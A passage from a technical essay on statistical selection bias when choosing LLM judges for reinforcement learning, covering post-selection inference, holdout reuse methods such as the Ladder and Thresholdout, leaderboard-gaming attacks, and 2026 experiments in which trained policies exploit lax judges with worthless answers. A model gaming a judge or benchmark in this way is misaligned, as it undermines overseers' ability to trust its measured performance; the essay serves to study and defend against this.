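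One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that found women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colors, but a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fit their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, while a similar study in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14 and compared them only with days 17 to 25. Each decision seemed natural given the data, so the researchers did not experience it as a choice. Gelman and Loken argue that the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests, but they do not accuse the researchers of searching for a significant result.

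A similar thing can happen with one judge in one run, if the team chooses which of the rubric's criteria to keep. Suppose it starts with ten equally weighted criteria, notices that scores on one have hardly moved, and drops it as uninformative. If the noise in each criterion's early rise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the criteria do not otherwise differ, dropping the flattest one adds about 0.3 points to the average measured rise. Dropping the flattest three adds 0.9. The policy has not changed, and with different noise the team would have dropped different criteria.

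The problem is small when real differences are large and measurements are precise, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge. A team can also avoid it by fixing the rubric and the analysis before the trial, as psychologists do when they preregister a study.

### Deliberate searching

Trying several analyses and reporting the best one is a more obvious source of error. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how badly a few ordinary choices can mislead researchers. They ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than the others, and the difference was statistically significant.

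They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. Each simulated researcher started with two groups of 20 observations and called a result significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
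| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four options acted independently, the combined rate would be about 36%. It is higher because a researcher can combine the options, testing every outcome with every control variable in every subset of conditions.

Checking results repeatedly as data come in also produces more false positives. In a simulation, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after each new one and stops at the first significant result or at 50 observations finds a false effect 22.1% of the time. Checking after every 20 new observations instead lowers the rate to 12.7%. A researcher who gets a significant result at the first check runs only one test but would have continued after a different result, so the simulation also covers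 the situation that Gelman and Loken describe.

Each of these choices has a counterpart in reward design:

| Choice in data analysis | Choice in reward design | How the data can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to report | Which judge to use | The team tries a second judge because scores under the first stay flat |
| Which control variables to include | How to word the judge's prompt | The team tells the judge to ignore formatting after reading some low-scoring answers |
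| Which conditions to keep | Which rubric criteria to count | The team drops a criterion that no answer meets |
| How many observations to collect | How long to run the trial | The team extends a trial that looks promising after 100 steps |
| When to stop collecting | At which step to compare the judges | The team stops when one judge is clearly ahead |

The percentages do not apply to choosing a judge, because they come from small psychology experiments and count false findings, whereas a team choosing a judge mainly cares about how large the error is. Repeating a psychologist's analysis on new participants will usually expose a result that was luck, but repeating the trial with a judge that won because of inflation will produce the inflation again.

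### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the disappointment that follows such choices the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, an analyst estimates the value of three equally good options. Each estimate is right on average, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the excess is about 2.

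The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper mistakenly gave 0.22 for a separation of one standard deviation.

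Gelman (2026), in the post *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and does not mean the decision was bad. If all the estimates are unbiased and equally noisy, and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Inflation is worse than the ordinary curse because it affects which judge wins as well as how good the winner looks. In the ten-judge example, inflation cuts the true gain from 1.54 points to 0.69 even without noise.

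Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about how much the options are likely to differ, using Bayes' rule, before choosing. With normal distributions, this shrinks each estimate toward the average:

expected true gain = average true gain + shrinkage factor × (measured progress − average measured progress)

shrinkage factor = variance of true gain / variance of measured progress

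In the example the factor is 1/9, so the winner's apparent lead of 4.6 points shrinks to 0.5, which is correct on average. Shrinkage can also change which judge wins when some have had more trials than others. A judge 5 points above average after one trial has an expected lead of 5/9, or 0.56 points. A judge 4 points above average after four trials has an expected lead of 4/3, or 1.33 points, because averaging has reduced its noise variance from 4 to 1.

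The remedy depends on the variance of the true gain, which a training pipeline does not record. A team could rerun some judges, find that noise accounts for 4 of the total variance of 9, and conclude that real differences between the judges account for the other 5. If it treated all 5 as true gain, it would multiply the observed lead by 5/9 and forecast a lead of 2.6 points, five times the real lead. The team would need gold measurements under several judges to learn that only 1 of the 5 is true gain.

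Shrinkage can also fail if the assumed distribution doesn't match the distribution of true effects. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Inference on Winners* that shrinkage removes the bias when the two match, but not in general otherwise. In their simulations, based on data about economic mobility in American neighborhoods, shrinkage with a normal distribution reduced the bias for the neighborhoods that looked best but did not eliminate it.

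### Intervals that allow for any selection rule

Statisticians have also developed methods, known as post-selection inference, that correct the confidence interval around the winner's result without assuming anything about how the true effects are distributed. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of an estimate. It contains the true effect 95% of the time for a judge chosen in advance, but only 78% of the time for the winner among ten equally good judges, and 28% for the winner among 50.

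Suppose the winner's score rose by 14.6 points in the trial and the runner-up's by 13.0. The noise in each of the ten results is independent and has a standard deviation of 2, which the team knows from reruns. The team wants to estimate the average rise in score that the winning judge would show over many reruns. That average includes the judge's inflation as well as the true gain, so an interval for it corrects for luck in the trial but not for the inflation. If the team ignored the selection, it would report 14.6 ± 3.9, or 10.7 to 18.5.

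*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) proposes making the intervals for all candidates wide enough that there is a 95% probability they are all correct at once. The interval for the candidate the analyst picks is then correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the reason for the choice. The paper deals with regression, where analysts choose which variables to include, but the idea applies to judges too. With ten independent results, each interval has to extend 2.80 standard deviations on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so the winner's interval runs from 9.0 to 20.2.

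This approach works without knowing the selection rule, so it covers a choice made by glancing at the training curves or after an argument in a meeting. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals must cover all the candidates simultaneously to protect against every possible rule, so no narrower set of intervals can offer the same guarantee.

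The team does need a complete list of the judges it could have picked. If it compares ten fixed judges, it has that list. Even a long list is workable, since the multiplier rises only to about 3.5 for 100 independent results and 4.05 for 1,000. But when a language model writes new rubrics in response to the policy's answers, other answers would have led to other rubrics, and nobody can list them all or say how noisy their results would have been.

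### Conditioning on the selection

A team that knows exactly how it chose can instead adjust its test to account for the choice. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) sums up this approach as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In the paper's example, scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 but test only those whose estimates exceed 1 in absolute value. The usual test calls an estimate significant if its absolute value exceeds 1.96, and should wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time when the true value is zero. Among the tested quantities that are really zero, it does so 16% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

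Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) showed in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* how to do this for a common method of selecting variables in regression. They wrote the selection as a list of linear inequalities that the data must satisfy. Given those inequalities, an estimate with normal noise follows a truncated normal distribution, a normal distribution with one or both ends cut off.

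Picking the judge with the highest score is also a list of linear inequalities, because the winner's score has to exceed each of the other nine. Andrews and colleagues derived the corrected interval for this kind of choice. Given the other scores, the winner's score in the example follows a normal distribution cut off below 13.0, since with a lower score the judge would not have won. For any possible long-run average m, the probability that the winning score is at least 14.6 is

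P(m) = [1 − Φ((14.6 − m) / 2)] / [1 − Φ((13.0 − m) / 2)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The 95% interval contains every m for which P(m) lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Solving for the two ends gives 5.0 and 18.4. The value at which P(m) is one half, 13.6, is an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and it is a point below the winner's raw score.

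The interval is wide because the winner beat the runner-up by only 1.6 points, less than one standard deviation of the noise. As Lee and colleagues explain, many averages are consistent with a score close to the cutoff. If the runner-up had scored only 8.6, the interval would run from 10.5 to 18.5, almost the same as the conventional one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that close contests make the expected length of this method's intervals infinite.

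Andrews and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a hybrid method, which conditions on the selection but also keeps the interval within a slightly widened version of the simultaneous one. If the team allots a tenth of the 5% error rate to that outer limit, the hybrid interval in the example runs from 7.8 to 18.5.

| Method | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the selection | 10.7 to 18.5 | 7.8 |
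| Simultaneous | 9.0 to 20.2 | 11.2 |
| Conditional on the selection | 5.0 to 18.4 | 13.4 |
| Hybrid | 7.8 to 18.5 | 10.7 |

The narrower hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee than the conditional interval. The conditional interval is correct 95% of the time among the cases where this particular judge wins, while the simultaneous and hybrid intervals are correct 95% of the time on average over all the judges that might have won. These corrections can matter in practice. When Andrews and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment were below the lower end of the conventional interval.

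Conditioning requires the exact selection rule and the scores that went into it. A script that runs ten trials of fixed length and picks the highest score can supply both. If an engineer also excludes one judge because the answers it scored highest looked odd, and extends two trials that seem promising, the inequalities no longer describe how the judge was selected. Berk and colleagues doubted that most data analysis could meet this standard, though they made an exception for well-conducted clinical trials.

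### Random selection and fresh runs

An automated pipeline can make the correction easier by adding some randomness to its choice. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick each candidate with a probability proportional to

exp(score / (τ × standard deviation of the candidates' scores))

where τ sets how random the choice is. Because they designed the lottery, they know the probability of every outcome for any set of scores, and they use it to correct the interval. In one of their simulations, intervals from the older conditional method were about six times as long as theirs.

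Drawing the judge at random means that the highest-scoring one sometimes isn't picked. For ten judges, the average loss in measured score is at most 2.3 × τ standard deviations. If the team accepts an average loss of up to half a standard deviation, it can set τ to 0.22. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge that scored 14.6 is then about 12 times as likely to be picked as the one that scored 13.0. A pipeline meets the method's requirements if it draws the judge by code and records the probabilities, and if nobody overrules the draw.

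Repeating the training run with the winning judge, from the same starting model but with a new random seed and new prompts, is simpler still. A conventional confidence interval around the new result is valid because the new data played no part in the choice. The team doesn't need to describe the selection rule or list the rejected judges. Statisticians usually get the same effect by splitting one dataset, using one part to select and the other to estimate. Fithian and colleagues object that splitting leaves less data for both steps, and in a regression example from Lee and colleagues it made the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. A team choosing among ten judges can use all its trials to choose, then do one more run, which adds about a tenth to the compute it has already used.

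### Choosing by one measure and estimating another

A fresh run with the same judge still measures true gain and inflation together. In the ten-judge example, the winner's lead would fall from 4.6 points to about 2.6 on average, of which only 0.5 would be true gain.

Andrews and colleagues also cover the case in which a researcher chooses by one measure and wants an interval for another. In reward design, a team could choose the judge by its own score and then estimate the gain in accuracy on labeled questions. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the accuracy estimate needs no correction, however many judges the team compared. Suppose the team has 1,000 labeled questions, and exactly one of the trained and untrained models is right on 10% of them. The standard error of the accuracy gain is then about 1 percentage point, so a measured gain of 3 points has a conventional interval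 of roughly 1 to 5 points.

That interval applies to the particular model that the winning trial produced. The team wants to know how the judge will do in the next run. For that question, the errors in the judge's score and in the measured accuracy may be correlated, because a lucky seed can raise both. The formula of Andrews and colleagues corrects for this, but it requires the correlation, which the team would have to estimate from reruns. Measuring accuracy on a fresh run of the winner avoids the problem. In either case, the labeled questions must have had no influence on the choice of judge, which is harder to ensure once a team uses the same questions to decide what to try next.

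## Reusing one set of checks over many rounds of choice

A team that trains a model in stages may want to choose a judge again at every stage, because the best judge depends on the current policy. Labels are expensive, so the team will probably check every choice against the same holdout, a set of labeled questions kept out of training and used only to check results. In the first round, a comparison on the holdout has only the ordinary selection bias of picking a winner. From the second round on, earlier results have influenced which judges the team compares, and this adaptive reuse of the data can cause much larger errors.

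### Why adaptive reuse is worse than many fixed tests

Running many tests does little harm if the team draws up the full list before it looks at the data. Suppose it measures k candidates on n independently drawn examples, and each example gives a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

probability that any of the k averages is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

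The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of candidates. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 10 candidates need about 1,200 labels, and 10,000 candidates need about 2,600.

The bound assumes that the candidates do not depend on the sample. Suppose that, by chance, long answers are right slightly more often in this holdout than in general. A judge that favors long answers will then do well, and the team is likely to include more judges of that kind in the next round. Their results will be too high for the same reason, and more measurements on the same holdout will not reveal the error.

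In an extreme example from *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018), a researcher writes down the names of 20 random people and then proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The hypothesis fits the sample perfectly but is absurd. An analyst who sees only test results, not the data, can make the same mistake more slowly by testing many weak hypotheses and combining those that did best.

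### High accuracy on random labels

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 numerical attributes each and labeled every example +1 or −1 at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. Half of the examples formed the training set and half the holdout.

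The simulated analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label in each half. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero. It then classified each example by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the largest training correlations. The vote's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout, about the same as on the training set.

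A short calculation reproduces this figure. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass the filter by luck. Their correlation with the holdout labels averages about 1.5 standard deviations, which is 0.015 for 10,000 examples. One such attribute would classify only 50.6% of the holdout correctly. But in a vote of all 500, the signal adds up to 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, while the standard deviation of the noise grows to the square root of 500, or about 22. The signal is 0.34 times the standard deviation of the noise, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%.

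If the analyst had fixed a list of 10,001 classifiers in advance, all of their holdout accuracies would have been within 2.5 percentage points of their true accuracies, with 95% confidence. But the classifier built from the first 10,000 results was off by 13 points. A team makes the same mistake if it tests rubric criteria one at a time on a holdout, keeps those that seem to agree with the gold labels, and then measures the finished rubric on the same holdout.

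Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. A participant submits random guesses for a set of yes/no labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 labels and 200 submissions, the same number as testing ten judges in each of twenty rounds, the vote appears to be about 60% accurate. With k submissions and n labels, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), whereas the error for submissions fixed in advance grows with √((log k)/n).

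### Counting the possible histories

The damage is smaller if the holdout reveals little in each round. Dwork and colleagues prove this with an argument based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down everything the holdout has revealed. If the answers so far could have taken only N forms, they can have led the team to at most N different next questions. The team can treat these questions as one fixed list and apply the standard bound to it.

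Suppose the team chooses among ten judges in each of twenty rounds. It wants every measurement to be within 0.05 of the true value, with 95% confidence for the whole process. As calculated above, a single round takes about 1,200 labels.

Suppose the team runs twenty rounds and learns only which of that round's ten judges won each time. When the last round begins, there are 10¹⁹ possible histories. Over all rounds and histories, the team could end up measuring about 1.1 × 10²⁰ different judges. The bound still gives only about 10,000 labels, because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

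The team could also use fresh labels in every round. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each round can have at most a 0.25% chance of failing, which takes about 1,800 labels per round, or 36,000 in total. With a reused holdout, each extra round adds only about 460 labels.

| What the team does | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|
| One round | 1,200 |
| Twenty rounds on one holdout, seeing only who won | 10,000 |
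| Twenty rounds on one holdout, also seeing the winner's score to the nearest percentage point | 27,500 |
| Twenty rounds with fresh labels each time | 36,000 |
| Twenty rounds on one holdout, seeing all ten scores to the nearest percentage point | 177,000 |

If the team looks at all ten scores, the argument no longer justifies reuse, because fresh labels would be cheaper. The figures are enough to cover any procedure the team might follow, so a well-behaved team will usually see smaller errors.

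They depend on several assumptions. The labeled examples must be independent draws from the population of interest. The ten judges in each round may depend on the earlier winners and on anything unrelated to the holdout, such as the training prompts, but nobody may read the labeled examples or look at unreported scores. The number of rounds and judges must have an upper limit from the start. Even under these assumptions, two measurements that are each within 0.05 can be wrong in opposite directions, so the winner could be up to 0.10 worse than the best judge. That margin is wide when judges differ by only a few points, and reducing the error in each measurement to 0.01 takes 25 times as many labels, or about 250,000.

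### Revealing only passes or records

Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout reveals only whether a candidate passed a test. The analyst can explore other data freely and propose candidates one at a time, but must stop after a set number of passes, k. If the analyst tries at most s candidates and each test wrongly passes a bad candidate with probability at most p, the chance of accepting any bad candidate is at most s^k × p.

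When the analyst stops at the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", so the analyst could have written out the whole sequence of candidates without consulting the holdout. In practice, nobody would want to plan 200 revisions in advance when the first might pass.

Suppose a team wants a judge that agrees with the gold labels at least 80% of the time, and passes any candidate that agrees on at least 85% of the holdout. For 95% confidence, it needs about 1,700 labels if it tries up to 200 candidates and stops at the first pass, or about 3,800 if it continues until three have passed. Both numbers are far below 10,000, but the test only finds an acceptable judge, not the best one. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate is for the opposite case, where the analyst expects few failures and has to stop after a set number of them.

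Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards, where participants want to know the best score so far. It works as follows:

1. The Ladder measures a new submission on the holdout.
2. If the submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best again, so the participant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

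Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.02 allows at most about 50 clear improvements, however many submissions there are. The history is therefore short enough for the counting argument. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n, and that no method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n. The guarantee does not cover the scores of submissions that failed to set a record.

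They also offer a version that sets its own margin, publishing a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while this version showed only a small bias.

The Ladder is less effective against a participant with several accounts, because each account reveals its own sequence of records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel training runs that check against the same holdout and share their results would weaken the Ladder in the same way.

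### When the choice hardly depends on luck

Counting histories treats every outcome as equally important, even if some are very unlikely. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace the count with a measure of how much the choice depends on noise:

average bias ≤ σ × √(2I/n)

Here σ measures how much the value varies from one example to another, and is at most 0.5 for values between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information between the choice and the measured results, which indicates how much we can infer about the noise in the data from the choice. It is zero if the team chose in advance. If the team picks the highest of m equally good candidates, I is the natural logarithm of m, and the bound becomes nearly exact as m grows. Picking at random among the top three of ten lowers I from ln 10 to ln(10/3).

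In the twenty-round example, I is at most 20 × ln 10, or about 46. With 10,000 labels, the average bias in the final winner's result is then at most 4.8 percentage points. This limit is lower when one judge in each round is clearly better than the rest. If that judge would win on 90% of alternative holdouts, and the other nine are equally likely to win on the remaining 10%, I falls to about 11 and the limit to 2.3 points.

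The bound limits the average error. Dwork and colleagues note that low mutual information does not make large errors extremely rare. A team also has to estimate I, which requires knowing how often other data would have led to a different choice.

### Thresholdout and differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst see numerical results but adds noise to some of them. The analyst has full access to a training set and can query the holdout only through the algorithm. Before it starts, the analyst sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each question, such as how accurate a certain classifier is, the algorithm does the following:

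1. It calculates the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus some random noise, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.
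5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout on the random-label data. In a second experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The training average is only a first guess, and Dwork and colleagues point out that a guess from any other source would work. A team choosing judges could therefore use the judge's own average score as the guess and compare it with gold labels on the holdout. Each check would use up some of the budget if the judge's scores were badly inflated, but almost none if they were inflated only a little.

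The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists first defined to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small.

Differential privacy also limits overfitting. Suppose a private algorithm uses the holdout to choose a classifier. Replacing one holdout example with a new one from the same population changes the probability of choosing any given classifier by at most a factor of e^ε. The chosen classifier's expected accuracy on a holdout example is therefore at most e^ε times its expected accuracy on a new one. Since accuracy is at most 1, holdout accuracy overstates accuracy on new examples by at most e^ε − 1 on average, or about 5 percentage points when ε is 0.05. *Preserving Statistical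 Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the stronger result that large errors are also unlikely.

Anything the analyst does with a private output is also private, so the proof holds however people or programs decide what to try next. Privacy also weakens slowly over many rounds, because the effective ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Doubling the holdout therefore allows about four times as many noisy answers.

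| How the holdout is used | Number of safe questions as the number of examples n grows |
|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | Proportional to n |
| Adaptive questions, averages with added noise | Roughly n² |
| Thresholdout | Exponential in n, if fewer than about n² questions reveal overfitting |
| A very slow algorithm that coordinates its answers | Nearly exponential in n |

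These growth rates leave out constants, which can be enormous. For 200 questions, a budget of 20 and an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the Thresholdout theorem requires about 119 million labels. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 holdout examples in their experiment, with settings below what the proof requires, and they say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. For a few dozen choices among judges, revealing only the winner gives a guarantee with far fewer labels.

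### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

The n² limit on adaptive questions is close to the best that any fast, general method can achieve. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this to about n². Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each example has enough attributes, the limits apply even to algorithms with unlimited computing power.

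In both proofs, a hostile analyst works out which examples are in the hidden sample. The analyst uses a technique for tracing pirated films, in which each customer's copy carries a different pattern of marks. The analyst's questions act as the marks, and accurate answers gradually reveal which examples the algorithm is using. Once the analyst knows nearly all of them, it can ask a question whose answer differs between the sample and the population.

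This analyst knows the true population and deliberately tries to cause an error, whereas teams that choose judges know much less and ask far fewer questions. For a holdout of 1,000 labels, n² is a million, so these theorems matter more for automated systems that query a holdout constantly than for a team making twenty choices.

### The labels have to measure the right thing

All of these methods help keep results on a sample close to those for the population it came from. They help with reward selection only if the holdout has gold labels. If it has the judge's scores instead, even an exact average of them includes all of the judge's inflation. Thresholdout would accept a lax judge's score without using any of its budget, because the judge is equally lax on the training set and the holdout.

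The answers being judged can also change during training. A holdout of labeled answers from the starting policy does not measure how well a judge scores the different answers the policy writes later.

The team can avoid this by keeping one set of questions and grading each new policy's answers to them. With an answer key, grading takes almost no work, so reusing 10,000 questions takes less work than collecting 1,800 new ones in each of twenty rounds, or 36,000 in total. If physicians have to grade the answers, reusing the questions takes more work. If the team trains a policy under each of ten judges in every round, testing all 200 policies on the same 10,000 questions takes 2 million grades, while testing each one on its round's 1,800 new questions takes 360,000.

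### How much overfitting happens in practice

Early reports suggested that reusing the same checks often causes real damage. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues cite competitions hosted by Kaggle, where participants see their scores on one test set during the contest and the organizers rank the final entries on another. They write that comparing the two scores frequently shows significant overfitting.

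Later, broader evidence is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi (2026) summarize two studies from 2019 in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested image classifiers on newly collected data and found that absolute accuracy changed, but newer models largely kept their gains over older ones. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard.

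Blum and Hardt had found the same in one Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries did slightly better on the final test set than on the reused one, but the difference could have been due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking.

Their explanation is that participants often behave like the Ladder. Someone who uses the holdout only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the old one gets very little information from it. Allouah and Duchi list other explanations from the literature, including the similarity of competing models, the structured way people use feedback, and features of the prediction problem such as the number of classes. Similar models make mostly the same mistakes, so chance has less influence on the difference between their scores. With many classes,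 a random guess is rarely right, so an attacker who relies on guessing learns less from each submission.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

Allouah and Duchi ask whether this good record will continue as benchmarks report more than one score. A model can be best at mathematics, at safety or at some weighted mix, so many more submissions can achieve a new best score on some criterion. They prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches a constant times that logarithm, the test set size must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. This holds even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately the best.

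They also attacked saved results from four benchmarks for language models. They combined two existing models using many random rules, each of which decided which model answered each prompt. They submitted these combinations, kept those with promising results, and built a final combination by majority vote. One version of each benchmark revealed the overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. A false winner is a final combination that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

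| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores | Score gap, overall score only | Score gap, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |

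The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score during an attack. In 90% of the 250 trials, it was no larger than the figure shown. No final combination ranked first on the held-out questions. When Allouah and Duchi required each published result to improve by more than half a percentage point, false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 8.4% with overall scores but only to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins helped further but could also hide real improvements.

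The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But the result applies naturally to rubrics, because a team that sees gold results for each criterion gets much more detailed feedback than one that learns only which rubric won.

### Does the good record apply to judges used in training?

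Training a policy against the selected judge does not by itself make the holdout less reliable. If the gold labels influence training only through the choice among ten judges, twenty rounds pass at most about 66 bits from the holdout to the policy, even if the policy receives millions of scores from the judge and however hard it is optimized. The figure of 10,000 labels therefore also applies to the trained policies' accuracy on the labeled questions, as long as the team sees only which judge won.

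The reasons competitions have shown only mild overfitting are weaker here, though. A script that always picks the highest-scoring judge responds to tiny differences that a cautious researcher might ignore, unless someone programs it to require a minimum margin. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, while an automated system can consult a holdout thousands of times a day. If the holdout records whether an answer is acceptable, it has only two classes, the easiest case for an attack based on guessing.

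Similarity between candidates may not last either. Two judges with slightly different prompts might agree on 98% of the starting policy's answers, so the difference between them can be measured precisely. But training can then favor the kinds of answers on which they disagree, and the two resulting policies may be very different. Allouah and Duchi's experiments do not test this, because they combined saved results from existing models and did not train a policy.

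The 66-bit limit also no longer applies if a system rewrites its rubric after reading the holdout answers that the judge got wrong. The new rubric can include details of individual labeled examples, so the system can overfit to them in a single round. It would then need separate gold labels to find out whether the new rubric is better.

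## Controlled experiments on which judges get exploited

The calculations so far predict that a rule based on rising scores will favor lax judges on hard tasks if their errors are systematic. Testing this requires changing only the judge while keeping the policy, prompts and training recipe the same. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, but none picked a judge by training speed and then checked how good the choice was, so the rule remains untested. Their results do show which flaws policies learn to exploit, how soon this happens, and how poorly a judge's leniency alone predicts the outcome.

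### A flaw matters only if the policy runs into it

Even if a judge always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, training can reinforce that answer only if the policy sometimes writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a language model that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The 36 main runs used seven such judges and tracked 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematical work but that some judges accept.

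Before training, the researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two shares by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step, which they call exposure. For example, if 2.1% of the policy's answers are of a certain kind and the judge accepts 61% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.021 × 0.61, or about 3.3.

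Policies exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's frequency alone in only 2.

Two of the judges allow an especially clean comparison, because one is a version of the other that its developers fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on 1,000 of the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right, scoring 0.979 against the original's 0.933. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of worthless answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test could not reveal this difference, because the policy's ordinary answers almost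 never include these kinds.

High accuracy is not a sign that a judge will be exploited either. A third judge had an accuracy of 0.985, accepted each of the worthless kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and was never exploited. A fourth, with an accuracy of 0.987, was exploited in both follow-up runs that used it.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were of the 14 kinds, and three runs that started without examples of them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples that included these worthless answers, which made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Six follow-up runs used only two kinds at a time, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and exposure again predicted the first flaw exploited in every run. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first when it has learned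 several kinds of worthless answer, but weak evidence about how often exploitation starts without such fine-tuning.

The result favors choosing a judge through trial runs rather than tests on fixed answers, because in a trial the judge scores what the current policy writes. But a trial helps only if the team measures something other than the judge's score, which also rises when the policy finds a flaw in the judge.

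### Exploits spread on hard problems

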